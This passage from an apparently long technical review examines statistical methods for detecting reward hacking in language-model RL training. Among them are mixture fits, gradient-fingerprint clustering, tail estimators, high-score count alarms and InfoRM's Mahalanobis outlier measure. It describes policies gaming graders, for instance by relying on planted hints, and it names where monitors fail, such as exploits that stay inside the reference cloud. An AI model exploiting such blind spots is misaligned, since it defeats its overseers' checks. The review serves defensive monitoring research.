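The calculation also assumes that scores are independent and that the ordinary distribution is known exactly. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derive the boundary for distributions that aren't normal and show that higher criticism still reaches it under mild conditions, but a monitor would have to estimate the ordinary distribution first. The boundary also changes with the spread of the exploit scores, according to work described in the review *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak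 Effects* (2014).

### Two uses of clustering in reward hacking research

Researchers have used clustering to counter reward hacking, but not to test a batch of scores for a small upper group. Viswanathan and colleagues use it to remove differences between scores that probably reflect noise. They run the reward model four times on each response, randomly switching off 2% of its units each time, to measure how much the score varies. They then group responses to the same prompt so that the scores of any two in a group probably differ by less than a set margin, and replace each score with its group's rank.

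On a benchmark of prompts with several equally good answers, the reward model GRM treated equal answers as equal 79% of the time with this method, up from 41%. It placed a good answer clearly above a bad one 83% of the time, down from 97%. In reinforcement learning with four reward models, clustered rewards outperformed the original ones by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and never underperformed by that much.

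These groups don't show why one response scores higher than another. Clustering suppresses small undeserved gaps between scores, but it can make training reinforce a large one more strongly. If fifteen ordinary outputs fall into one group and an exploit falls into the next, the ordinary outputs each get a score of 1 and the exploit gets 2. The exploit's advantage in GRPO is then about 3.9, up from 2.7 with the scores in the earlier example.

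In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) study pass/fail tasks, where exploits can't be detected from the score. For each response, their method instead computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that response more likely, and compresses the result into 1,024 numbers. K-means, an algorithm that groups points around centres, then uses these numbers to split the responses into two groups. To label the groups, a strong language model, standing in for a human expert, reads the 16 responses nearest each centre.

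In the mathematics and coding tasks, the researchers had planted the correct answer in the prompt as a disguised hint. They could check whether each correct response relied on the hint by swapping in a wrong one and seeing if the model then failed. On coding, the method reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of around 80%, compared with about 10% for a language model that read the reasoning.

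K-means tends to produce groups of similar size, which is a weakness for early detection. Wang, Pham and colleagues report that performance fell once more than 90% of responses were exploits. A very small exploit share causes the same difficulty when K-means runs on scores alone. In the running example, splitting off the exploit would reduce the average squared distance to the group centres by 0.16, but splitting the ordinary scores in half would reduce it by 0.64, so K-means would split the ordinary scores instead. A mixture fit doesn't have this tendency, because it estimates the exploit share.

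### Inspecting a cluster

The gradient experiment also shows that a group's label can mislead. On coding, the language model judged 94–100% of the examples it read from the "clean" group to be honest, but only 55–59% of the group passed the hint-swapping test. The group was still cleaner than the other, where only about 9% passed, but more than 40% of its responses relied on the hint. The gap between the language model's judgments and the test results may come partly from the choice of examples, because responses nearest a centre need not be typical of the group. Reading a random sample as well would help.

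The assumption of two groups can also be wrong. On a logic task, a third group appeared by step 25, and the method's accuracy fell because it still divided the responses into two.

A small upper group of scores could come from exploits, correct answers to a hard problem, or just the long tail of a skewed distribution. Watching whether the group grows doesn't show which of these is the source. By Faria and Smith's formula, a group with a 1% share and scores 4 points above the rest would grow to about 7% under the ideal policy at β = 2, whether it contained honest answers or exploits.

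Someone therefore has to read the outputs, and the mixture fit shortens this work by ranking them. With the running example's true values, an output that scores 4 has a 97% probability of belonging to the upper group, and one that scores 3 has a 36% probability. That leaves about five outputs per step to read. Where possible, a check that doesn't depend on the original grader should follow, such as running hidden tests on code or removing a suspected hint. The hint-swapping test was more reliable than the language model's reading, but it works only after someone has guessed the exploit.

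## Measuring the upper tail of reward model scores

A mixture fit uses every score in the batch, while tail statistics use only the highest few, which contain most of the evidence for a small exploit cluster. Researchers first applied tail statistics to reward models to measure how quickly very high scores become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this rate affects whether a KL penalty can limit reward hacking, then measured the tails of two reward models.

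### Why a heavy tail defeats the KL penalty

Kwa and colleagues write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the reward model's error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Otherwise its tail is light, as the normal distribution's is.

Suppose a policy copies the reference policy, except that it produces outputs scoring above some high value t a fraction 1/t of the time. However large t is, those outputs add about 1 or more to the average score. If p(t) is the reference policy's own probability of scoring above t, the KL divergence is roughly

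(1/t) · ln[(1/t) / p(t)]

With a heavy tail such as p(t) = 1/t³, the divergence is 0.09 at t = 100 and 0.002 at t = 10,000, so the penalty shrinks towards zero while the policy keeps its gain. With normal scores, p(t) falls so fast that the divergence grows instead, from about 5 at t = 10 to about 50 at t = 100.

The same construction works for a gain of any size, so if scores are heavy-tailed, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence. If the heavy tail comes from the error X, true quality need not improve at all. In the notation of the mixture model, the exploit share ε is very small, the separation δ is very large, and their product stays the same.

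Kwa and colleagues prove that if error is light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. They add that independence does not seem to hold in practice. Earlier experiments had found that quality fell under strong optimisation, which light tails alone would not explain.

To show the heavy-tailed case, they trained a small Pythia model on a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". Even with the KL penalty adjusted during training to keep the divergence near 0.5, the score passed one billion and the outputs filled with "the". Clipping the rewards would have prevented this. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies a different penalty and also makes its rewards heavy-tailed on purpose.

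### The measurements on Pythia and Starling

The two reward models were Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 short responses that Llama 7B-chat generated from random openings. These responses are closer than random tokens to what a policy would write.

The main tool was the Q–Q plot, which plots each sorted score against the value that a chosen distribution would give at the same rank. If the points form a straight line, the distribution fits. If they bend upwards at the right-hand end, the scores have a heavier tail than the distribution.

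Pythia's scores for random tokens were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores for Llama's responses were too, and their plot against an exponential distribution bent downwards, a sign of a light tail. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, one outlier stood apart on the exponential plot, and the Hill estimator, a measure of tail heaviness, was about 0.20 among the highest scores.

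Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the researchers also searched for high-scoring inputs with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method that repeatedly changes tokens to raise the score. The best input scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's responses, but Llama would almost never write it, since the natural logarithm of its probability was about −1,340. A policy that produced this input 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.4 from Llama and an average score only about 0.02 higher. A policy with the same divergence could instead produce only the highest-scoring 1 in 600,000 of Llama's responses.

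Kwa and colleagues concluded that the tails looked light. They measured scores rather than errors, but a light-tailed score usually means a light-tailed error. Their sample of 16,000 responses is a bigger limitation for a monitor. If Llama produced an exploit once in 100,000 responses, the sample would probably miss it, yet training could still make it common.

### What a Hill estimate of 0.20 means

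The Hill estimator takes the k highest scores, x₍₁₎ to x₍ₖ₎, and compares them with the next one down:

H = (1/k) · Σ ln(x₍ᵢ₎ / x₍ₖ₊₁₎), summed over i = 1 to k

If the probability of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−1/ξ), then H estimates ξ, the tail index. When ξ is 0.2, a score is 32 times less likely to exceed 2x than to exceed x. Since H depends on k, analysts draw a Hill plot, which shows H for many values of k. A long flat stretch in the plot suggests a heavy tail, and the height of that stretch estimates ξ.

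H can't be negative, so light-tailed scores also give positive values. For a large sample from N(0,1), H is 0.21 for the top 5% of scores, 0.13 for the top 1% and 0.08 for the top 0.1%. An estimate of 0.20 is therefore weak evidence of a heavy tail unless it stays near 0.20 as k shrinks. Kwa and colleagues interpret Starling's plot as consistent with a light tail.

The Hill estimate also depends on where the score scale has its zero. Adding 5 to every score lowers the estimate for the top 1% from 0.13 to 0.04. Reward model training leaves the zero point arbitrary, so Hill estimates from two reward models are hard to compare.

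### Peaks over a threshold

The peaks-over-threshold method doesn't depend on the zero point. It chooses a high threshold u, keeps only the scores above it, and subtracts u from each. For a wide class of distributions, these excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution as u rises. The probability that an excess is larger than y is then

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, ξ = 0 gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means that scores have an upper limit. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use a simple estimate of the shape:

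ξ = (S² − Ȳ²) / (2S²)

where Ȳ is the average excess and S² its variance. For an exponential distribution, the standard deviation equals the mean, so this gives zero.

Lowering the threshold leaves more scores to fit, so the estimate varies less from sample to sample, but it can also bias the estimate because the Pareto approximation may be poor at lower scores. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) bases the threshold on the average cost, which keeps many samples, and reuses samples from earlier policies to reduce the variance further. The paper studies control tasks, not language models, and uses the fit to train safer policies. Pérez Mendoza and Godin choose the threshold with a series of goodness-of-fit tests, and abandon the Pareto fit if no threshold passes.

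With k scores above the threshold, the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k. In a training step of 512 scores, about 26 lie in the top 5%, so the standard error is around 0.2, which is too large to distinguish a normal tail from a moderately heavy one. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two sets of scores with 80% power requires about 1,570 scores above the threshold from each set. If the threshold is set at the top 5%, each set needs about 31,400 scores, or 61 training steps.

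Small samples can give misleading estimates of ξ. In Zhou's pilot on toxicity scores, which had 100 excesses per condition, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. A goodness-of-fit test on the pilot data had not revealed the problem. In another comparison, two language models appeared to differ at the 97th percentile but at none of the other four thresholds tried. Zhou recommends reporting ξ over a range of thresholds and treating an estimate as reliable only if it is stable across them.

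### Tails of newer reward models

Several later studies support the view that the tails are light, at least for responses to a single prompt. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) sampled 5,000 completions of each of two partial solutions to a competition problem and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2. The full distributions were irregular, but the top 20% of each closely matched the tail of a normal curve, with R² values of 0.996 and 0.999 on Q–Q plots. R² is usually high on such plots because both axes are sorted, so these values are weaker evidence than they look. Nine more partial solutions gave similar plots.

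In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Q–Q plots of 8,192 scores for each of four prompts show that scores within a prompt need not be normally distributed. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had several reward models score every token as a one-token response to the same prompt, and all the distributions had a long right tail. These tails aren't necessarily heavy in the sense Kwa and colleagues use, and a policy rarely answers with one token.

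*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) rescaled the scores of 1,024 responses for each of 500 prompts to lie between 0 and 1, then applied a Hill estimator to each score's distance below 1. It found tails ranging from light to heavy. On that scale, a heavy tail means that many responses score close to the maximum, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier one.

Light tails don't rule out reward hacking. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Six recent reward models scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often had a larger variance.

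If both groups are normal and the wrong answers are more spread out, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one when N is around

exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w those for wrong ones. If correct answers average 1 point more but have a standard deviation of 1 against 1.3 for wrong answers, this happens at about 260 responses. Beyond that, picking the highest score increasingly picks wrong answers, although neither group has a heavy tail.

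All of these studies score the outputs of fixed models, so they describe what ordinary scores may look like at the start of training but not how the tail changes once a policy finds an exploit.

### How a cluster imitates a heavy tail

Heavy tails and separated clusters can each occur without the other. A tail is heavy if the probability falls slowly as scores rise without limit, while a cluster is an excess of scores around one value. Faria and Smith found two groups of scores for individual prompts, each roughly normal and therefore light-tailed. Conversely, a heavy-tailed distribution can have a single peak and produce a few isolated scores far above it.

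In the running example, both the ordinary and the exploit scores are normally distributed, so the tail is light. Yet the tail estimates change a lot when 1% of outputs are exploits. The table shows values calculated for very large samples, using Pérez Mendoza and Godin's formula for the Pareto shape.

| Threshold (percentile of ordinary scores) | Hill, no exploits | Hill, 1% exploits | Pareto ξ, no exploits | Pareto ξ, 1% exploits |
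|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 0.21 | 0.32 | −0.13 | 0.16 |
| 99th | 0.13 | 0.33 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| 99.9th | 0.08 | 0.29 | −0.07 | −0.51 |

Without exploits, the Hill estimate falls steadily as the threshold rises. With exploits, it levels off near 0.3, and analysts look for such a flat stretch as a sign of a heavy tail. It drops only at higher thresholds, to about 0.1 for scores above 5. Hsu and colleagues warn that score distributions with several peaks can also make their method's tail estimates unreliable.

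The Pareto shape is more informative because it changes from positive to strongly negative as the threshold rises, which is a possible sign of a cluster. At a low threshold, many small excesses from ordinary scores are mixed with a few large ones from exploits, so the tail looks heavy and the shape is positive. Above the 99.9th percentile, about nine in ten scores are exploits, so the fit mainly describes the cluster, and the shape is negative because the cluster thins out quickly above its mean of 4.

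A poor fit is another possible sign. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026), which studies search results, not rewards, notes that a second population in the tail makes scores depart from the Pareto form and raises goodness-of-fit statistics. Neither sign would help much within one step. At an exploit share of 1%, about 30 of the 512 scores lie above the 95th percentile of ordinary scores. The exploits raise ξ by 0.29 at that threshold, which is only about 1.5 standard errors. Pooling ten steps would make the change visible but would delay detection.

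### What a capped scale does

An upper limit on scores distorts the results of both methods. Zhou scored completions from four language models with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier whose scores lie between 0 and 1. Above the 95th percentile, ξ was between 0.91 and 1.21, which would mean extremely heavy tails even though the scores are bounded. For one model, the estimate at the 99th percentile was −1.01 because many scores were bunched just below 1.

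Zhou then converted each score s to ln(s/(1 − s)), which removes the limit. At the 99th percentile, the estimates now lay between −0.18 and 0, and the Pareto distribution fitted the scores for all four models. Kwa and colleagues used unbounded reward model scores, so this problem doesn't affect their results.

The conversion can't make these estimates work for a judge that gives whole-number ratings from 1 to 10. If the 50 highest ratings in a step are all 10, a Hill estimate based on the top 20 is zero, whether those outputs are excellent or exploits. With a Pareto threshold of 9, every excess equals 1, so S² is zero and the formula for ξ fails.

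### Counting scores above a high percentile

A monitor can detect an excess of scores in the upper tail without estimating the tail's shape. It can score a large sample from the reference policy, find the 99.9th percentile, and count how many scores in each training step are above it.

For ordinary scores in the running example, the 99.9th percentile is 3.09. A step of 512 ordinary scores has an average of 0.5 scores above this threshold. An exploit output has an 82% chance of scoring above it, so at ε = 1% the five exploits raise the expected count to 4.7. An alarm that fires when four or more scores exceed the threshold goes off falsely in 0.2% of steps and has about 69% power. The table gives the alarm's calculated power for other shares and separations.

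| Exploit share | Power at δ = 2 | Power at δ = 3 | Power at δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 9% | 26% |
| 1% | 4% | 33% | 69% |
| 2% | 13% | 77% | 98% |
| 5% | 57% | over 99% | over 99% |

At ε = 1% and δ = 4, the count test is far more sensitive than a test on the average score, which has a power of about 25% even with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Flagging counts of 3 or more would raise the count test's power to 85% and its false-alarm rate to 1.5%.

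The percentile matters as much as the count. Ordinary outputs produce about five scores above the 99th percentile per step, so keeping false alarms near 0.2% requires setting the alarm at 13 or more, which gives a power of only 20%. At the 99.99th percentile, an alarm at 2 or more has a false-alarm rate of 0.13% and a power of 83%. This looks like the best choice, but it requires an accurate estimate of a value that only one ordinary score in 10,000 exceeds.

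Even the 99.9th percentile is hard to estimate. Only 10 of 10,000 reference scores lie above it, and a count of 10 has a relative standard error of about 32%. The true proportion of ordinary scores above the estimated cut-off could easily be 0.07% or 0.13% instead of 0.1%. The false-alarm rate would then be 0.05% or 0.5%, although the power would stay between about 65% and 74%. The error doesn't average out over a run, because the monitor uses the same cut-off at every step. With 100,000 reference scores, the false-alarm rate would range only from 0.13% to 0.27%.

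A Pareto fit can estimate the 99.9th percentile from more of the data, for example by extrapolating from the 500 scores above the 95th percentile in a sample of 10,000. If the tail is exponential, this reduces the standard error of the estimate by only about a fifth. A poor fit could add more error through bias than this removes, so scoring more reference outputs is safer.

The tail's shape still determines how well the count works. Suppose ordinary scores follow a heavy-tailed t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The 99.9th percentile is then 5.9, well above an exploit mean of 4, so only about 3% of exploit outputs exceed it. The alarm's power at ε = 1% drops from 69% to about 0.5%. The light tails that Kwa and colleagues found therefore help monitoring as well as the KL penalty.

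On a capped scale, the count is always zero if the judge gives the top rating to more than 0.1% of the reference policy's outputs, because the 99.9th percentile is then the top rating and no score can exceed it. The count works normally when the reference policy almost never earns the top rating, and each new top rating is then an output worth reading.

The calculation also assumes that the 512 scores are independent. If one prompt tends to receive unusually high scores, several of its 16 outputs may pass the cut-off together, and four ordinary answers to that prompt are enough to trigger the alarm. In practice, a monitor would also need a higher alarm threshold, because it performs hundreds of tests per run and because real improvement in the outputs also pushes scores over a fixed cut-off.

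## Comparing the policy with its reference

A cut-off taken from reference scores goes out of date as soon as training improves the policy's ordinary scores. If genuine improvement raises every ordinary score by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate for four or more scores above 3.09 rises from 0.2% to 23% per step. A monitor therefore needs a prediction of how the reference scores should change during training, so that it can look for departures from that prediction.

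### Two-sample tests on scores

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of scores could come from the same distribution. Suppose the policy and the reference policy each answer the same 32 prompts 16 times, and one grader scores all 1,024 outputs.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test draws the empirical distribution function of each set, the same kind of staircase that the dip test uses, and takes the largest vertical gap between the two:

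D = max over x of |F_policy(x) − F_ref(x)|

The Mann–Whitney test pairs every policy score with every reference score and computes the fraction of pairs in which the policy's score is higher. If the distributions are the same, the expected fraction is one half.

Neither test is good at finding a small exploit cluster. At δ = 4, an exploit share of ε produces a gap of 0.95ε between the two empirical distribution functions. The 5% threshold for two sets of 512 scores is about 0.085, so the gap reaches it at an exploit share of 8.9%. The Mann–Whitney fraction rises by about ε/2, which is 0.3 standard errors at ε = 1%. Both tests use only the ranks of the scores, so an exploit that scores 4 counts for no more than an ordinary output that beats nearly every reference score.

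Both tests detect small improvements. If training raises all scores by half a standard deviation, the policy has the higher score in 64% of the Mann–Whitney pairs, nearly eight standard errors above one half. A rise of about 0.13 standard deviations is enough to reach the 5% threshold. Because training is meant to raise scores, both tests soon reject the null hypothesis in any successful run and keep rejecting it until the run ends.

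Using the same prompts for the policy and its reference also affects the false-alarm rate. Suppose average scores differ between prompts with a variance of 1, and scores for the same prompt also have a variance of 1. If the two sets of scores came from different prompts, a comparison of averages at the 5% level would reject about half the time even with an unchanged policy, because it treats 16 answers to one prompt as independent evidence. With shared prompts, the differences between prompts cancel and the false-alarm rate drops to about 0.6%, but the test loses power. Ranking the scores within each prompt and then summing the results brings the rate back to 5% and recovers that power.

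### How training should reweight the scores

The rule that the ideal policy reweights outputs by exp(r/β) follows directly from the training objective. For one prompt x, define

Z = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over all outputs y

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) substitutes π\* into the objective. For any policy q, this gives

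E_q[r] − β · KL(q ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β · KL(q ‖ π\*)

The term β ln Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The objective therefore reaches its maximum only at q = π\*. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it independently.

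The factor exp(r/β) depends on an output only through its score, so all outputs with the same score s gain or lose probability in the same proportion. If p_ref is the density of the reference scores for a prompt, the ideal policy's scores have the density

p\*(s) = p_ref(s) · exp(s/β) / Z

For normal scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, completing the square in the exponent gives

−(s − μ)²/(2σ²) + s/β = −(s − μ − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) + constant

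The curve's mean rises by σ²/β and its variance stays the same, as in Faria and Smith's result for each part of a mixture. A change in the variance, or any other change in shape, therefore needs an explanation.

This leads directly to a test on the ratio of the policy's score variance to the reference policy's. The table compares the calculated sensitivity of this test with that of the two-sample tests, for 512 scores from each policy at a two-sided 5% level. Each entry is the change at which the expected value of the test statistic reaches its threshold, ignoring sampling noise.

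| Test | Rise in all scores | Exploit share at δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.21 | 8.9% |
| Mann–Whitney | 0.13 | 7.1% |
| Ratio of variances | never | 1.2% |

A monitor can use the same reasoning to correct the count of high scores. If the average has risen by 0.5, raising the cut-off from 3.09 to 3.59 brings the false-alarm rate back to 0.2%. The power at ε = 1% stays at 69% as long as the exploit scores have also risen by 0.5, as the formula for mixtures predicts.

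### Assumptions behind the reweighting rule

Normality is the easiest assumption to relax. For scores with any distribution, the derivative of the variance with respect to 1/β is the third central moment, which is positive when the longer tail is on the right. For the gamma curve with a skewness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, reweighting at β = 2 raises the variance by 31%. A 2% exploit share would raise the variance as much in the running example, but here no output is an exploit. The rule also needs Z to be finite. For this gamma curve, Z is infinite when β is 0.25 or less, and for a heavy-tailed distribution it is infinite at every β. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) avoids an infinite Z by assuming a finite set of possible outputs. Outputs of limited length do form a finite set, but if their scores are heavy-tailed, the ideal policy would concentrate on the few highest-scoring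 ones.

A monitor can avoid assuming a shape for the score distribution by reweighting actual reference scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses this method to simulate KL-regularised training without running it. It gives each of 8,192 reference responses to a prompt a weight proportional to exp(r/β), then uses weighted averages over the pool to estimate averages under the trained policy. The method works only while the policy stays fairly close to its reference. If scores are normally distributed and the mean score rises by half a standard deviation, the weighted pool is as informative as about 6,400 equally weighted responses. That number falls to about 150 after a rise of two standard deviations, and to about one after a rise of three.

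The rule applies to each prompt separately and can fail when prompts are pooled. Suppose half the prompts have scores with a variance of 0.25 and half have a variance of 2.25, all centred on 0. At β = 2, the average scores of the two halves rise by 0.125 and 1.125. Because the halves move apart, the pooled variance grows from 1.25 to 1.5, even though the rule holds exactly for every prompt. This 20% rise is larger than the 16% rise from the 1% exploit in the running example.

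A more serious difficulty is that real runs stop far short of the ideal policy. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried KL penalties between 0.0001 and 1 and found that 0.001 worked best with a standard reward model. With σ = 1, the ideal policy at that setting would have an average score 1,000 standard deviations above the reference policy's. No run achieves this, so a monitor should not compute the expected rise from β. It can instead choose the strength of reweighting that reproduces the policy's current average score, and then compare the shapes of the distributions. This also works for runs that periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) points out that reweighting can accumulate over these replacements, so the total may be much stronger than β alone implies.

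Choosing the strength this way assumes that a half-trained policy lies on the path of reweighted distributions between the reference policy and the ideal one. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) explains that these distributions achieve the highest possible average score for each amount of KL divergence, and that many training methods aim for them. A policy can still leave the path during training, but a developer can check for this by comparing its KL divergence with the minimum needed for its rise in average score. If scores are normally distributed, a rise of m standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least m²/2. A policy whose average has risen by one standard deviation at a divergence of 5, ten times the minimum, has also changed in many ways that the rise does not require, and its score distribution may not keep its shape.

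Even when all the assumptions hold, a match with the prediction doesn't show that the policy is free of exploits. If the reference sample contains a few exploits, reweighting gives them a larger share of the sample, and a policy that uses them can match the prediction. A developer should therefore look for a second cluster in the reweighted reference scores as well as in the policy's own scores. A mismatch is most informative when it comes from outputs so rare under the reference policy that the sample missed them.

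### Flagging a policy by its behaviour

A monitor can compare policies as well as scores. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduces an anomaly-detection task called Polynomaly. The detector gets one trusted policy, which people have checked, and must label other policies acceptable or problematic. The policies were trained on deliberately flawed rewards to control cars in a traffic simulation or restrictions in a simulated COVID-19 epidemic.

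The baseline detectors ran the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, measured how far its probabilities for the next action differed from the trusted policy's in the same situation. They then took either the average or the range of these differences. The main performance measure was the probability that a detector gives a random problematic policy a higher anomaly score than a random acceptable one, which would be 50% for a detector that guesses.

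Every detector put fewer than 60% of the pairs of problematic and acceptable policies in the right order on at least one of the five tasks, so a developer who doesn't know what the exploit looks like can't tell which to use. Two of the detectors used the average Jensen–Shannon divergence and the range of the Hellinger distance, which both measure how much two policies differ. On the epidemic task, the average ordered 45% of pairs correctly and the range 88%. On one of the traffic tasks the average did better, with 89% against 74%. The comparisons were also small, since the epidemic task had six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, and its percentages represent 19 and 37 of 42 pairs.

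Polynomaly evaluates whole policies, so it doesn't identify which actions were exploits. For language models, the best-documented comparison with a reference works on single responses.

### The Mahalanobis outlier measure

The researchers behind *InfoRM* developed the measure in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. It uses the short list of numbers into which their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response. Training makes the list predict which of two answers people preferred while carrying as little other information as possible, and the score depends on the list alone. The measure has four steps:

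1. Run InfoRM on responses from the reference policy and from the current policy, and keep the representation of each, a list of 128 or 256 numbers.
2. Compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the reference representations. For each representation s from the current policy, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
3. Convert d² to a p-value. If the reference representations are normally distributed, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are numbers in the list.
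4. Report the share of responses with a p-value below 0.01. The paper calls this share the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, or MOP.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a response is from the mean in standard deviations instead of raw units. Suppose a representation has two uncorrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 in the reference responses. A response 2 units from the mean on both has d² = 1 + 16 = 17 and a p-value of 0.0002. A response 2.83 units away on the first number alone is equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but its d² is 2 and its p-value is 0.37. In a comparison on Llama2-7B, the Mahalanobis distance clearly separated exploits from other responses, while the two groups overlapped heavily under ordinary distance.

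The experiments covered the language models Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered prompts from 15 datasets before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 then labelled a response as an exploit if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. On every model and dataset, the labelled exploits lay much farther from the reference cloud than the policy's other responses, which mostly stayed within it.

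The researchers also tracked MOP during training, for all four models on three datasets and for Llama2-7B on all 15. MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply when the policy trained against a standard reward model, but it stayed low throughout when the policy trained against InfoRM with an added penalty on the Mahalanobis distance.

### How many exploits MOP could see

With 128 numbers in the list, d² averages 128 for reference responses, and the 1% threshold is about 168. A response that differs from the cloud along a single direction must be about 6.3 standard deviations away to have a 50% chance of exceeding that threshold. At 4 standard deviations, the separation in the running example, the chance is about 9%. A one-sided 1% threshold on the score alone would catch 95% of exploits at that separation. MOP is less sensitive than a score threshold in the direction of the score, but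 it can detect departures in every other direction, including exploits with unremarkable scores.

The same insensitivity means that genuine improvement raises MOP only slightly. If higher scores correspond to movement along one direction of the representation, a genuine rise of two standard deviations increases the expected share of outliers from 1% to about 2%. The two-sample tests would reject at a much smaller rise.

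The p-value cut-off of 0.01 is too lenient for detecting a rare exploit. Suppose the measure flags every exploit, however small the exploit share. A clean batch of 512 responses then has about 5 outliers on average, and an exploit share of 1% raises this to about 10. An alarm set at 10 or more outliers has a false-alarm rate of about 4% and a power of 56%. With a cut-off of 0.001, a clean batch averages only 0.5 outliers, and an alarm set at four or more has a false-alarm rate of 0.2% and a power of 81%. These figures depend on accurate p-values, however, and there are reasons to doubt that the published procedure produces them.

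### Whether the p-values can be trusted

The chi-squared distribution applies only if the reference representations are normal. The paper makes them approximately normal by keeping only those inside an ellipsoid that contains most of the data. This filtering doesn't change what the reference policy writes. If 5% of its responses lie far outside the ellipsoid, a policy unchanged by training will produce them at the same rate, and the measure may flag most of them. MOP would then start near 6% instead of 1%.

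The theory also treats the mean and covariance of the cloud as known, but both are estimates. A covariance matrix for 128 numbers has 8,256 separate entries, and errors in them make new responses look farther away than they are. By calculation, with 1,000 normally distributed reference responses, the measure would flag about 14% of new responses from the same policy, and with 10,000 it would flag about 1.4%.

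In practice, the researchers also pass the representations through a mapping that preserves local structure, which they say makes exploits easier to distinguish as outliers. A mapping to fewer dimensions would reduce the error in the covariance estimate. But if developers fit the mapping to the policy and reference responses together, it can pick out directions in which the two sets differ by chance, and the p-values no longer have their original meaning.

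All three problems affect the value of MOP more than how it changes during training. A share that stays near 14% for hundreds of steps and then jumps to 60% is still a warning, even if neither number is a correct outlier rate. The published evidence consists of sharp rises like this late in training. Detecting a 1% exploit share would also require a stable and accurate baseline.

### The labels and the choice of reward model

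MOP is a count of outliers, so the paper's observation that it rises when outliers emerge in the representation is no evidence that it detects reward hacking. The evidence is the match between outliers and GPT-4's labels. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), by several of the same researchers, reports 97.5% agreement when two expert annotators checked labels of this kind on general dialogue. That is reassuring, but raw agreement depends on how common exploits were among the checked cases. If 5% were exploits, labelling everything clean would give 95% agreement. On summarisation, the researchers found exploits hard to describe to GPT-4, so they used outliers in InfoRM's representation as the labels. The annotators agreed with 95% of these, which is modest support for the outlier method that doesn't depend on GPT-4.

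The three kinds of exploit that GPT-4 looked for are all easy to see by reading the response. A confident, well-organised answer with a false claim would fit none of them, so these experiments don't show whether such an answer would be an outlier.

The method also doesn't transfer to ordinary reward models. In a standard reward model's representation, responses were more scattered and outliers did not reliably correspond to exploits. A developer must therefore train an InfoRM model for monitoring, though the policy can train against a different grader, as it did in the runs where MOP rose. Using InfoRM for both training and monitoring weakens the evidence, because a policy penalised for Mahalanobis distance will have a low MOP whether it has stopped exploiting the grader or has found exploits that stay inside the cloud. For runs with this penalty, GPT-4's labels and its comparisons of response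 quality are better evidence than MOP, and they also favoured the penalty.

### The Cluster Separation Index and early stopping

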